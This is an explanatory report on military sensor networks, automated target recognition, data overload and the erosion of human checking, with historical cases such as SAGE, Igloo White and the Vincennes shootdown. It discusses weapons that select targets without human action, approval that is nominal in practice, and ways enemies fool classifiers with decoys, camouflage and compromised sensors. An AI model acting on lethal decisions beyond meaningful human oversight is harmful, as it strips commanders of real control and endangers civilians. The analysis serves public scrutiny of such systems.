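# Military sensor networks and the delegation of weapons control and strategic command to automated systems

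## Military sensors, the networks that join them, and the levels of command

A military sensor network consists of devices that observe an area, such as satellites, drones, radars and microphones, and the radio links and computers that carry and combine their data. Armed forces use these networks to find targets, warn of attacks and keep commanders informed. The devices now produce more data than people can examine, so armed forces use software for a growing share of the work between detecting an object and firing at it. Some weapons complete the attack on their own, while others leave the decision to a person, who may not be able to tell whether the software is right.

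### From one detection to a strike

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an army has buried a small seismic sensor beside a road. The sensor registers vibration, and a program inside it matches the pattern to a heavy tracked vehicle and sends a one-line radio message with the time and place. The message turns a nearby camera towards the road. Image-recognition software trained on earlier pictures labels the camera's picture "tank" and gives the label a score. At a command post, another program looks for more data on the same place and time, such as a radar satellite's image or a burst of radio traffic, and merges everything into one entry on a digital map. This process, called sensor fusion, combines readings into a single estimate of what is where.

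Ranking software then puts the entry on a list of proposed targets, a step known as target nomination. An officer looks at the nomination and approves it. Staff or software pick a weapon within range, a crew fires it, and a drone films the spot so that analysts can assess the result. Soldiers call the whole sequence, from finding a target to assessing the attack, the kill chain.

Fusion can combine several weak hints into what looks like strong evidence. Suppose one heavy vehicle in ten on this road is a tank, so the odds start at 1 to 9. If the seismic program reports "tracked vehicle" five times as often for a tank as for other heavy traffic, its report raises the odds to 5 to 9, or 36 per cent. If the camera software is six times as likely to output "tank" for a tank as for anything else, the odds rise again to 30 to 9, or 77 per cent. The second multiplication is valid only if the two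 sensors' errors are independent. A tracked excavator shakes the ground much as a tank does and may also look like one when half hidden by trees. Both reports are then wrong for the same reason, so 77 per cent overstates the probability that the vehicle is a tank.

### What the sensors record

Militaries combine sensors because each type has limits. Optical satellites take detailed pictures but need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out their own pulses, so they work at night and through cloud, though their images take more skill to interpret. A drone's video camera can follow a moving vehicle for hours, but its field of view is narrow and an enemy may jam its radio link. Acoustic and seismic ground sensors detect people and vehicles under trees, but only at short range. Intercepted signals can reveal a transmitter's position and sometimes the content of a message, but they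 do not prove who is using the radio. Wearable devices report soldiers' position or heart rate, which helps commanders keep track of friendly troops.

*A Review on Internet of Things for Defense and Public Safety* (Fraga-Lamas, Fernández-Caramés and colleagues, 2016) describes how such data travel. Satellites, aircraft, ground stations and soldiers send radar, video, infrared and radio readings to a central platform, which produces a shared map and distributes it up and down the chain of command. Senior headquarters see the whole area, a platoon sees its own surroundings, and a combat pilot gets a prioritised feed merged with readings from the aircraft's own sensors. Each user therefore sees a selection of the data, much of it chosen by software.

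### The Internet of Battlefield Things

Engineers use the phrase "Internet of things" for everyday objects that carry sensors and exchange data over a network. Kott, Swami and West (2016), who all worked for US Army research organisations, applied the idea to war in *The Internet of Battle Things*. The paper summarises a planning meeting that the US Army Research Laboratory held in November 2015. Their network, now usually called the Internet of Battlefield Things, joins sensors, munitions, vehicles, robots and worn devices that exchange data and can act on it. In a large city, an army would also use civilian devices that it does not own. The meeting's participants thought a million connected things per square kilometre was a reasonable research target.

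Kott and colleagues expected human attention to limit such a network more than anything else, including radio capacity. The meeting's participants guessed that software would have to shrink the data by a factor of about 10^15 before people could use them, which is like reducing a million gigabytes to a single byte. To do this, the researchers proposed layers of "information brokers", programs that combine and interpret data at each stage, starting inside the sensor itself. They admitted that these layers make it harder to get back to the underlying data. Someone at the end of the chain who doubts a report may have only another summary to check it against.

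The researchers were just as concerned with deception. If software learns what normal activity looks like, an enemy can repeat a harmless pattern until the software accepts it, then hide an attack inside the pattern. The researchers hoped that large numbers of sensors of different kinds would help the defender, because it is difficult to fool them all consistently at once.

All of this was a forecast for 20 to 30 years ahead, made by people setting a research agenda, so it is good evidence of what army scientists were aiming at but not of what any army has built. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, expected that humans would be unable to control so many devices directly, or would only decide whether to take a specific destructive action. They assumed that munitions would stay under human control because the combatants would respect a ban on offensive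 autonomous weapons, but added that nobody could predict what other countries would decide.

### Tactical control and strategic command

That last destructive action belongs to tactical control, which covers the single attack: this weapon, this target, now. Strategic command covers whether a country goes to war, widens a war or uses nuclear weapons. (Armed forces usually put a third level, the planning of campaigns, between the two.)

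Delegation raises different problems at each level. A mistaken tactical decision can kill everyone in a vehicle or a building, while a mistaken strategic decision could start a nuclear war. The people who make strategic decisions may have only minutes, because they depend on early warning from the satellites, radars and staff that report a missile attack in progress. Testing also differs, because an army can try out its tank-recognition software on thousands of pictures of tanks, but nobody has a recording of a real nuclear missile attack.

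Automation at lower levels of command can also affect decisions at higher ones. Heads of government may make every strategic decision themselves but rely on data that software has sorted several levels below them. A strike proposed by software and approved by a junior officer can also cause a crisis that those leaders did not choose but have to deal with.

### Three kinds of software

How a piece of military software works determines how it fails and how well a person can check it, but news reports tend to call all such software AI.

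Some programs follow fixed rules that a programmer writes in advance. A rule might, for instance, tell the system to treat any object approaching a ship above a certain speed and on a certain heading as a missile. This kind of automated defence is old. Fraga-Lamas and colleagues cite the US Navy's Aegis combat system when describing fire control that can respond to threats automatically. An engineer can read a fixed rule and predict what it will do, but the system will apply the rule just as strictly in cases the programmer never imagined.

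Engineers train an image classifier by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match theirs, rather than by writing the conditions themselves. The trained classifier then gives a label and a score, but no reason. Kott and Stump compared the battlefield with ImageNet, the large public collection of labelled photographs that helped to launch modern image recognition. An ImageNet picture usually has one main subject, whereas pictures from the field are full of half-hidden objects, few of the pictures come with labels, and the enemy may have arranged some of them to mislead. An attacker can also fool a classifier by making small changes to an image, without inside knowledge of the system. Classifiers have improved since 2019, but an enemy still decides when to show its newest equipment, so labelled pictures of it are likely to be scarce when they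 are most needed.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to produce text by processing very large amounts of it. Military staff can use them to summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. Their mistakes are hard to spot because a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, the AI company Anthropic supplies tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. The company fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. One product can contain several kinds of software, as the US military's Maven Smart System does.

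### Where the person stands

A decision-support system is software that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition also covers weapons that an operator can override, as long as they need no further input to attack. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition in full.

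Specialists describe a person's role by its position relative to a loop of decisions. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens, a human on the loop can only interrupt, and a human out of the loop can do neither. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, which corresponds roughly to a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, includes in this class "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has picked.

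A machine can change class when its owner changes its orders. Just Security's 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, gives the Altius drone as an example. Its American maker, Anduril, has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to attack. The V2U, a Russian drone, is at the far end of the scale. Ukrainian intelligence, an interested party, says it can choose and attack targets without an operator.

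The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a separate note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that this requirement does not mean a human in the loop. It can be met if a person assesses the situation and decides to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or curtails human judgment.

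The hardest cases concern how precisely a person must specify the target. The Pentagon accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as something an operator can select. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones against such a formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft spotted it. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 20 kilometres an hour, a tank covers nearly 7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search area could exceed 130 square kilometres. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander or the software selected them.

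A United Nations expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, has also drafted a description of autonomous weapons. Under its *Rolling Text* of 18 December 2025, a weapon can count as autonomous even when a human operator has set the parameters of the target. In September 2026 the group's chair told United Nations delegates that a weapon can still fit the description when an operator names a category of targets and leaves the system to find and attack members of it. Under that reading, a swarm that searches an area for "tanks" is autonomous, but whether it is autonomous under the Pentagon's wording is debatable. Also in September 2026, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed on the group's text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

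These definitions all start from the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, objects to this and argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is now a weapon system in its own right. If so, the rules for weapons should cover some of what armies call decision support. The obvious reply is that a person still makes the decision, but the strength of that reply depends on what the person can actually do.

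### Authority on paper and authority in practice

Formal delegation means that rules or design give the software authority to act without approval. An outsider with access to the orders and settings can tell whether this has happened. Delegation in practice means that a person must approve the software's proposals but lacks the time or information to check them, and it can occur even when the orders look strict.

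Suppose the vehicle on the road was the excavator. The approving officer sees a map entry, the word "tank", a score of 77 per cent and a small picture with trees in it. She cannot check the seismic recording, because the sensor transmitted only its one-line conclusion. No drone is free to take a second look, and other nominations are waiting. She has full authority to refuse, but nothing on her screen shows that the two sensors made the same mistake. If she approves, the log will record a human decision. She could have caught the error under the same rule if she had had a drone overhead and ten minutes to spare.

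In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without public disclosure, and NDTV reported the details. The doctrine describes humans as initiating actions in current practice, and envisages future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts can be accurate, since the doctrine's phrase concerns future systems and the official was describing the present, but neither shows how much the human can check. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" want a legal standard for how much control is enough.

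### The kinds of evidence

Delegation in practice leaves few traces, so researchers have to study it in several ways. Counts of data and staff show how much people could have checked, but not how much they did check. Inquiries into older systems had logs and witnesses, but the software was simpler. Observers of current systems see only what the operators choose to show them, and investigators of strikes often know the damage in detail without knowing what the software proposed. Experiments can isolate the effect of automated advice, though the volunteers are not making decisions in a war. The nuclear record contains very few real alarms, and nobody faces real consequences in theoretical work or war games. Legal analysis can establish who should answer for a strike, but not who was actually in control.

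Even official auditors rarely get inside access, and the access they do get is partial. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

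## How much data the sensors produce and how much people can check

American officials have warned since at least 2010 that their sensors collect more data than their analysts can examine. Most of the numbers behind this warning come from agency heads who were asking for money or software, and the numbers depend heavily on what counts as examining a picture.

### What the satellites collect

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates U.S. spy satellites. In 2024 it launched the first satellites of a new constellation in low orbit, which has since grown to nearly 200 satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. The NRO (2026) reported that this constellation made more than 400,000 collections in 2025, or about 1,100 a day, but did not define a collection. If each one is a single picture that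 an analyst can read in ten minutes, 23 analysts on eight-hour shifts could read a day's output, but they could not keep up if each one is a radar scan of a whole coastline. The count of collections leaves out those made by the NRO's older satellites.

The NRO says its revisit times, the gaps between one look at a place and the next, are getting shorter, but it gives no figure. Defense One (2024) quoted the agency's director, Chris Scolese, on what the growing constellation would achieve: "Now you can't hide because you're constantly being looked at." Brett Markham, deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses the imagery, said in May 2026 that some people believed the agencies could already know everything all the time. He added, "I wish that were true" (ISS Tracker, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*). Even with an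 hourly revisit, a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can be 60 kilometres away by the next picture.

Commercial companies add much more. According to an undated Federal News Network report, Planet, an American company that photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day, had 150 satellites taking 1.5 million pictures a day. NGA passes commercial pictures on to the rest of the US government. Whitworth (2025), its director at the time, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that it delivered more than 325 million unclassified images in 2024. That figure counts deliveries, so a popular picture may be counted thousands of times.

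His successor, Bredenkamp (2026), told Congress in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Tripling in six years means growth of about 20 per cent a year, which is fast for an agency that has to hire and train people but much slower than earlier officials predicted.

### The eight million analysts

The most famous of those predictions came in June 2017, when Robert Cardillo, then NGA's director, said the agency would need eight million imagery analysts to examine by hand the commercial satellite imagery it expected to have over the next 20 years. Breaking Defense (2017) published the text of his speech. Federal News Network reports a different NGA estimate of six million.

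The published passage does not include the number of pictures Cardillo expected or the time an analyst would spend on each, but Planet's output allows a rough check. At ten minutes a picture, 1.5 million pictures a day would occupy about 31,000 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Each picture would have to take almost 43 hours to occupy eight million analysts. Cardillo must have assumed far more imagery than Planet was producing, or far more time spent on each picture.

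Cardillo also said that there might be a million times more geospatial data within five years. According to Whitworth, NGA now stores more than 290 petabytes with Amazon's cloud service. A millionth of that is 290 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, and NGA certainly held more than that in 2017. Cardillo may have meant the world's data rather than his agency's, but his numbers are better read as rhetoric than as estimates of how many staff the agency would need.

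He told Federal News Network that early in his career, a picture that no analyst examined simply "went into the library", where someone might fetch it later. Agencies were therefore leaving pictures unexamined long before they had hundreds of satellites. They still cannot employ 31,000 people to examine one company's pictures, so the share that nobody looks at has surely grown.

### Drone video

Staffing for drone video is easier to track because the US Air Force assigned a fixed crew to each patrol, a round-the-clock watch over one area that takes several aircraft. Patrols rose from 5 in 2004 to 65 in 2014, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015), which Truthout reprinted.

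In *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), Lance Menthe and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that works for the Air Force, calculated how many analysts it would take to watch the service's video. The official standard was 30 video analysts per patrol, which kept seven on duty at a time after allowing for shifts, leave and illness, although most sites made do with three or four on duty. The Air Force had also begun to deploy wide-area cameras such as Gorgon Stare, which filmed several square kilometres and could send out ten or more separate close-up views. A planned successor might send 65. By 2015 the Air Force could have had about 3,900 views to watch. At 30 analysts per view, that would require 117,000 people, or a third of the active-duty Air Force.

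The researchers called this figure a fictitious "scare number". Using the real minimum crews would halve it, and they doubted that every close-up needed its own crew. Lieutenant General Larry James, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, soon cited the figure without their warning. He told a conference that RAND had found a need for more than 100,000 analysts and concluded that "we have to let the machine do all that", according to *Let the Machine do It* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In a 2013 interview with the magazine, he compared the same figure with the roughly 6,000 analysts he had. At that point only a few aircraft carried wide-area cameras. By the official standard, the 65 patrols of 2014 needed 1,950 analysts for their ordinary cameras.

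Analysts kept up with live video for a time. In 2009, American drones recorded about 24 years' worth, as much as 24 cameras running nonstop all year, and people watched all of it as it came in. *Military Can't Keep Up With Drone Intel* (Spak, 2010) reports that officials had also hoped to search the archive for long-term insurgent movements, but had analysed only a small fraction of it.

Giving each analyst more screens does not solve the problem. RAND's researchers reviewed British experiments from the 1970s in which volunteers watched staged footage of a prison and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious. With one screen, they caught every incident but raised about five false alarms an hour. They caught 83 to 84 per cent of incidents with four or nine screens, and 64 per cent or less with sixteen. Performance also dropped in the second hour.

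Real surveillance is harder than the one-screen test, in which the volunteers knew some of the things to look for and did not have to wait long for them. General James Cartwright, then the second most senior officer in the US military, complained in The Washington Times (2010) that analysts stared at "Death TV" for hours waiting for a single target. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, described in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) how five people watched one feed all day and still missed a lot.

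### Sensors on the ground and in civilian hands

The most quoted figure for ground sensors is one million connected things per square kilometre, which army researchers discussed in 2015. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, explained how such a density might arise by imagining a brigade in a large city, where one apartment building can contain thousands of connected devices.

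*Internet of Intelligence* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) cites a forecast by the networking company Cisco of 29.3 billion connected devices worldwide by 2023. Spread evenly over the Earth's land, that is about 200 per square kilometre, or one five-thousandth of Kott's density. Devices cluster where people live, however. In a district with 20,000 residents per square kilometre, a million things per square kilometre would mean 50 for each resident, which is conceivable if every light bulb and electricity meter counts, though not in farmland. Purpose-built military networks are far sparser. The United States scattered sensors along supply routes during the Vietnam War, and Ukraine listens for drones with thousands of microphones, fewer than one per square kilometre of the country.

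Kott expected a brigade's devices to interact "willingly or unwillingly" with civilian ones, and armies already use some civilian devices as sensors. In January 2024 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that Russian intelligence had hijacked two webcams in Kyiv to watch the city's air defences during a missile attack. In May 2025 American, British and allied agencies warned in a joint advisory that Russian military intelligence had targeted more than 10,000 internet-connected cameras, mostly in Ukraine, to track aid shipments. Intruders of this kind usually look for cameras reachable over the internet, try common passwords and then watch the video. Some civilians volunteer information through the Ukrainian app ePPO. A person who notices a drone or missile points a phone towards it and presses a button, and the app sends the phone's position and direction to the air defence forces.

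A street camera can watch one junction all day, which few satellites can do. But the army using it did not choose where it points, may not know whether its clock is right, and cannot be sure that the enemy has not found it too.

### What software does to the flow

Software cuts this flow in several steps. The satellite or drone can process pictures on board first and transmit only the parts that seem interesting. Scolese (2026), in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, said that the NRO is adding such on-board recognition, and that its constellation will outgrow what human operators can manage. Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 and counting satellites* (2025) reports that he wants users to be able to ask how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait and have the system arrange the imaging. Filtering on board saves radio capacity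 and time, but if the filter drops the part of a picture that shows a tank, nobody on the ground can check it.

The next step is detection, in which a classifier marks objects and labels them. The NRO offers its analysts detection across hundreds of object classes. In video, software can also follow an object from frame to frame and flag certain activities. *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Millard, Menthe and colleagues, 2013) assessed these video functions for live and archived footage.

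Change detection software lines up a new picture with an older one of the same place and marks what differs. This suits an airfield or a barracks, where an analyst knows what is normal and wants to know when something changes. Snow, shadows and harvests also change the picture, so the software has to filter them out. It will also miss a launcher that is in the same spot in both pictures.

The next step is to fuse data from different sensors. After 2001, the NRO combined intercepted signals with satellite imagery to mark the probable positions of roadside bombs so that troops could avoid them, which Scolese says saved many lives. He admitted that fusion software often works from measurements that nature or an enemy has obscured, and that people cannot always verify its answers immediately.

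Finally, ranking software sorts the alerts so that people can start with the most urgent. This step can matter as much as detection, because people may never check an alert that is 5,000th on the list.

In Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026), NGA's director describes a division of labour in which AI "handles the volume" and people supply critical thinking and context. How well this works depends on the software's mistakes, because people can judge only the objects it shows them.

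### Measured accuracy

Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and grew into the Maven Smart System, which the US military now uses to find and manage targets. According to Nordot's summary of an early 2024 Bloomberg report, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. This is the source of critics' frequent claim that Maven is right about 60 per cent of the time. DeepLearning.AI's *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports the finding less precisely, referring to "objects" instead of tanks.

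An older figure of 60 per cent comes from a different test in December 2017, when Maven's software labelled people, cars and buildings in video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. The software was correct about 60 per cent of the time after a few days and about 80 per cent after just over a week of updates, according to a Defense One article that Deep Blue Horizon (2017) reproduces. The two 60 per cent figures do not confirm each other, because the tests used different objects, sensors and versions of the software.

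It is also unclear what these percentages measure. Recall is the share of real targets that the software detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real targets. A program that labels everything a tank has perfect recall but poor precision. The summaries of Bloomberg's comparison give how often soldiers and software correctly identified tanks, but not how often either mistook something else for a tank.

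The drop in performance in snow fits what Manson found. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, reports that models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The software also struggled to recognise Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled pictures, so adapting it to a new country was slow and expensive. In 2022, however, American teams retrained models overnight on pictures of the Russian column outside Kyiv. In Afghanistan, though, the software detected people whom human screeners had missed. Manson also reports that automatic target recognition has not been successful on board drones, which have less computing power than a data centre, although the software sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer.

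Image recognition has improved since early 2024, and the 60 per cent figure may well be out of date, but official statements do not include a newer one. In 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA had accredited its first two detection models and cut the delay in Maven's models by 80 per cent, but he did not give the models' error rates. He also described a system that lets troops train a new model in the field in hours or days, which should help with unfamiliar terrain if they have pictures to train it on. In testimony in April 2026, Bredenkamp credited computer vision with faster work but gave no accuracy figure.

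### Why most alerts can be false

Even a classifier much better than 60 per cent can produce mostly false alerts when targets are rare. Suppose the software examines 1,000,000 objects, of which 1 in 1,000 is military. It detects 90 per cent of the military objects and mistakes 1 per cent of the others for military ones. The calculation is short:

- True alerts: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- False alerts: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
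- Precision: 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) = 8.3 per cent

Eleven out of twelve alerts are wrong. At five minutes each, checking all 10,890 takes about 908 hours, and at the end of it the analysts still know nothing about the 100 military objects that the software missed. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters:

| Assumption changed | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Hours to check |
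|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 908 |
| Recall of 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% | 915 |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% | 158 |
| 1 object in 10 is military | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% | 8,250 |

Precision improves greatly when the false-positive rate falls or when the same software is used in an area full of military equipment, but better recall hardly improves it. A classifier that works well at a tank depot may therefore be close to useless for searching a province. The last row also shows that good precision does not save work, since people still have to check 99,000 alerts.

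How many real targets a limited staff sees depends on how well the software ranks the alerts. Twenty analysts on one eight-hour shift can check 1,920 of the 10,890 alerts. They will see all 900 real targets if the ranking is perfect, and about 160 if it is no better than chance.

These rates are invented, but the scale is realistic. Whitworth spoke of "the millions of detects we get a day". People could not investigate even one million a day, because at five minutes each that would take more than 83,000 hours. They could glance at each one for ten seconds, which would take about 2,800 hours, or one shift for 350 analysts.

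### How an enemy defeats volume

The calculation assumes that the enemy isn't trying to deceive the software. Suppose the enemy sets out 1,000 decoys that the software can't distinguish from real military vehicles. The software flags 900 of them, which lengthens the list by only 8 per cent. Analysts can remove the 9,990 ordinary false alerts, such as buses and combine harvesters, by looking at the pictures. But if the decoys also fool the analysts, the checked list will contain 900 real military vehicles and 900 decoys.

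More pictures of the same kind would not help, because a decoy looks the same in each one, but a different kind of sensor might. In the example, adding a second sensor with the same error rates and independent errors would cut the ordinary false alerts from 9,990 to about 100 and keep 810 of the true ones. But decoy makers can design for other sensors too, adding metal to reflect radar or a heater to imitate an engine.

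Camouflage lowers recall instead. If netting hides half of the vehicles the software would otherwise find, the 900 true alerts become 450, and checking every alert would not reveal the rest. Scolese said in May 2026 that adversaries are developing sophisticated ways to camouflage their equipment and activities, although the NRO also says that its larger constellation makes hiding harder. Both can be true, because more frequent passes catch vehicles moving in the open but help less in finding those that stay under netting.

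Old records can mislead without enemy involvement. A database entry listing a building as a barracks may have been right when an analyst wrote it. New pictures can help correct it only if a person or program compares them with the entry, and each new sensor adds entries that need the same upkeep. An outdated record is at issue in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Kott considered malicious software on the sensors perhaps the most dangerous threat. Operators can notice when a jammed sensor goes silent, but a compromised sensor keeps sending correctly formatted reports on time, with the contents that the enemy wants. Fusion software may treat these reports as additional evidence. Hijacked civilian cameras are an obvious weak point, because an owner who discovers the intrusion can leave the camera running and stage scenes in front of it.

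### Whether overload is a choice

An army with more sensor data than its analysts can check could collect less, examine a sample, hire more analysts or strike more slowly. If it does none of these things, it is partly responsible for the overload.

Demand for data makes it unattractive to collect less. Colonel Jim Cluff, who commanded drone squadrons in Nevada, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he faced "an insatiable demand signal". Scolese said in March 2026 that users who already get data fast want them "even faster than that", according to NRO's *Dr. Scolese speaks at AAS Goddard Space Science Symposium* (2026). There is also a reasonable argument for storing pictures that nobody has time to examine, because after an attack analysts can search the archive to see where the attackers came from, and they could not have known beforehand which pictures they would need.

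An analyst who samples every tenth picture can estimate how many tanks a country has but will miss about nine tenths of them, so sampling is of little use for finding one mobile launcher. As a compromise between sampling and watching everything, RAND's researchers proposed that the Air Force organise analysts by area instead of by aircraft and have people constantly watch only the video that needed it, such as footage of troops under fire.

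Hiring more analysts can help more than the slogans suggest. In the example, 114 analysts could cover the 908 hours in one shift, and a large air force could afford that many. The Air Force has hired contractors to watch drone video, and NGA is still recruiting. Hiring eight million analysts was never realistic, but checking the alerts that might lead to an attack doesn't require that many.

There are far fewer strikes to check than pictures. If an air force plans 100 strikes a day and wants five hours of checking for each, it needs 500 hours, or 63 analysts on eight-hour shifts. The shortage of people is a good reason to let software search the imagery, but a much weaker reason to let it decide what to attack. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson thinks that speed is already making it harder to cross-check information in a system that draws on more than 179 data feeds. Commanders can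 usually wait for more checks on a fixed target such as a building, but not on a launcher that will drive off in ten minutes. More analysts would not help much with the launcher, and the commander has to choose between firing on a poorly checked alert and letting it go.

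## Inquiries into earlier sensor networks that directed weapons

Armed forces have had to choose between firing on a poorly checked alert and letting a target go since they first connected computers to radars. Four earlier networks are documented well enough to examine how people handled this choice. The sources on SAGE and Igloo White are mainly official histories and historians' accounts. The shootdowns by USS Vincennes and by Patriot batteries led to formal inquiries, and the Vincennes investigators also had recordings from the ship's computer.

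### SAGE

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the first large network in which computers turned radar readings into steering orders. The US Air Force opened the first SAGE sector in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radars sent the distance and direction of each echo over telephone lines to about two dozen direction centres. At each centre, an IBM computer joined successive echoes into tracks and displayed them on screens.

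Operators pointed a light gun at an echo to make the computer track it. Identification staff compared the tracks with filed flight plans to identify them, and an officer decided whether to send a fighter or a missile. The computer then calculated where the weapon and the bomber would meet and radioed a course to the fighter. In later fighters such as the F-106, the signal could go straight to the autopilot. The computer could also steer the Bomarc, an unmanned missile able to carry a nuclear warhead, until the missile's own radar picked up the target.

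SAGE was never used in combat, so there was no wartime failure for an inquiry to examine. The nearest equivalent is Sky Shield, a series of exercises between 1960 and 1962 in which American and British bombers played the attackers. Roger Mola reported in Air & Space magazine in 2002 that nearly half of the low-level flights escaped detection and that the defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of the bombers. Gaps in radar coverage probably explain much of this, since a computer cannot direct a fighter towards an aircraft that no radar has detected. By the time of the exercises, the main threat was shifting to ballistic missiles. SAGE could not stop these, and the United States built separate systems to warn of them, which also produced false alarms.

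### Igloo White

Igloo White applied the same idea to trucks. In the summer of 1966, 47 scientists from a group known as the Jasons told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that bombing North Vietnam had had no measurable direct effect on its ability to support the war in the South. They proposed a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors instead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, record their estimate that the barrier would need, among other things, 1,600 acoustic sensors a month and about $800 million a year, mostly for mines and bomblets. The batteries lasted two weeks, so 1,600 sensors a month would have kept only about 740 working at any one time.

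According to the official Air Force history, *The War against Trucks*, McNamara at first also wanted a manned barrier along the border between the two Vietnams. The part that the Air Force built and ran from late 1967 monitored the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of supply roads through neutral Laos. Aircraft dropped spike-shaped seismic sensors that buried themselves in the ground and acoustic sensors that hung from the trees by parachute. An aircraft circling overhead relayed their signals to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM mainframes processed them.

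The sensors lay in rows along the roads, so the computers could calculate a convoy's speed and direction. If sensors a kilometre apart respond three minutes apart, the convoy is moving at 20 kilometres an hour and will reach a ford 5 kilometres further on in 15 minutes. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*, the centre passed such predictions to commanders, who sent the attack aircraft. People therefore formally made every decision to attack, but they often had little information except a computed position. The historian Paul Edwards, in *The Closed World* (1996), describes attacks in which computers guided the aircraft to the coordinates and released the bombs without anyone on board seeing a truck.

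It was also hard to see what the bombs had hit. By Edwards's account, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed about 35,000 trucks, at a cost approaching $1 billion a year. Over four years that is more than $100,000 per truck, even if the claim is correct, which it almost certainly isn't. Edwards quotes a 1971 Senate staff report, according to which the previous year's claimed kills greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. Reconnaissance crews found far too few wrecks, and airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" consumed them overnight. In 1972 North Vietnam could still mount a major offensive in the South with tanks and heavy artillery.

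Some of the bombs fell on empty jungle because the North Vietnamese had learned to fool the sensors. Edwards mentions bags of urine, which set off chemical detectors designed to find people, and tape recordings of truck engines. The website The Ho Chi Minh Trail repeats stories that troops moved the sensors. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how many attacks such tricks misdirected. The inflated truck count is better documented, and it resulted more from how the Air Force assessed damage than from the sensors, which may have been quite good at detecting traffic. In 1968, sensors had helped the besieged marines at Khe Sanh aim artillery at troops approaching the base.

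Wartime sensors led General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, to predict in an October 1969 speech that forces would use data links, computer-assisted intelligence and "automated fire control" to locate, track and target an enemy "almost instantaneously". He thought the Army was no more than ten years away from such a battlefield.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and comments by two officers senior to him. The report uses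 the Aegis tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes between take-off and impact.

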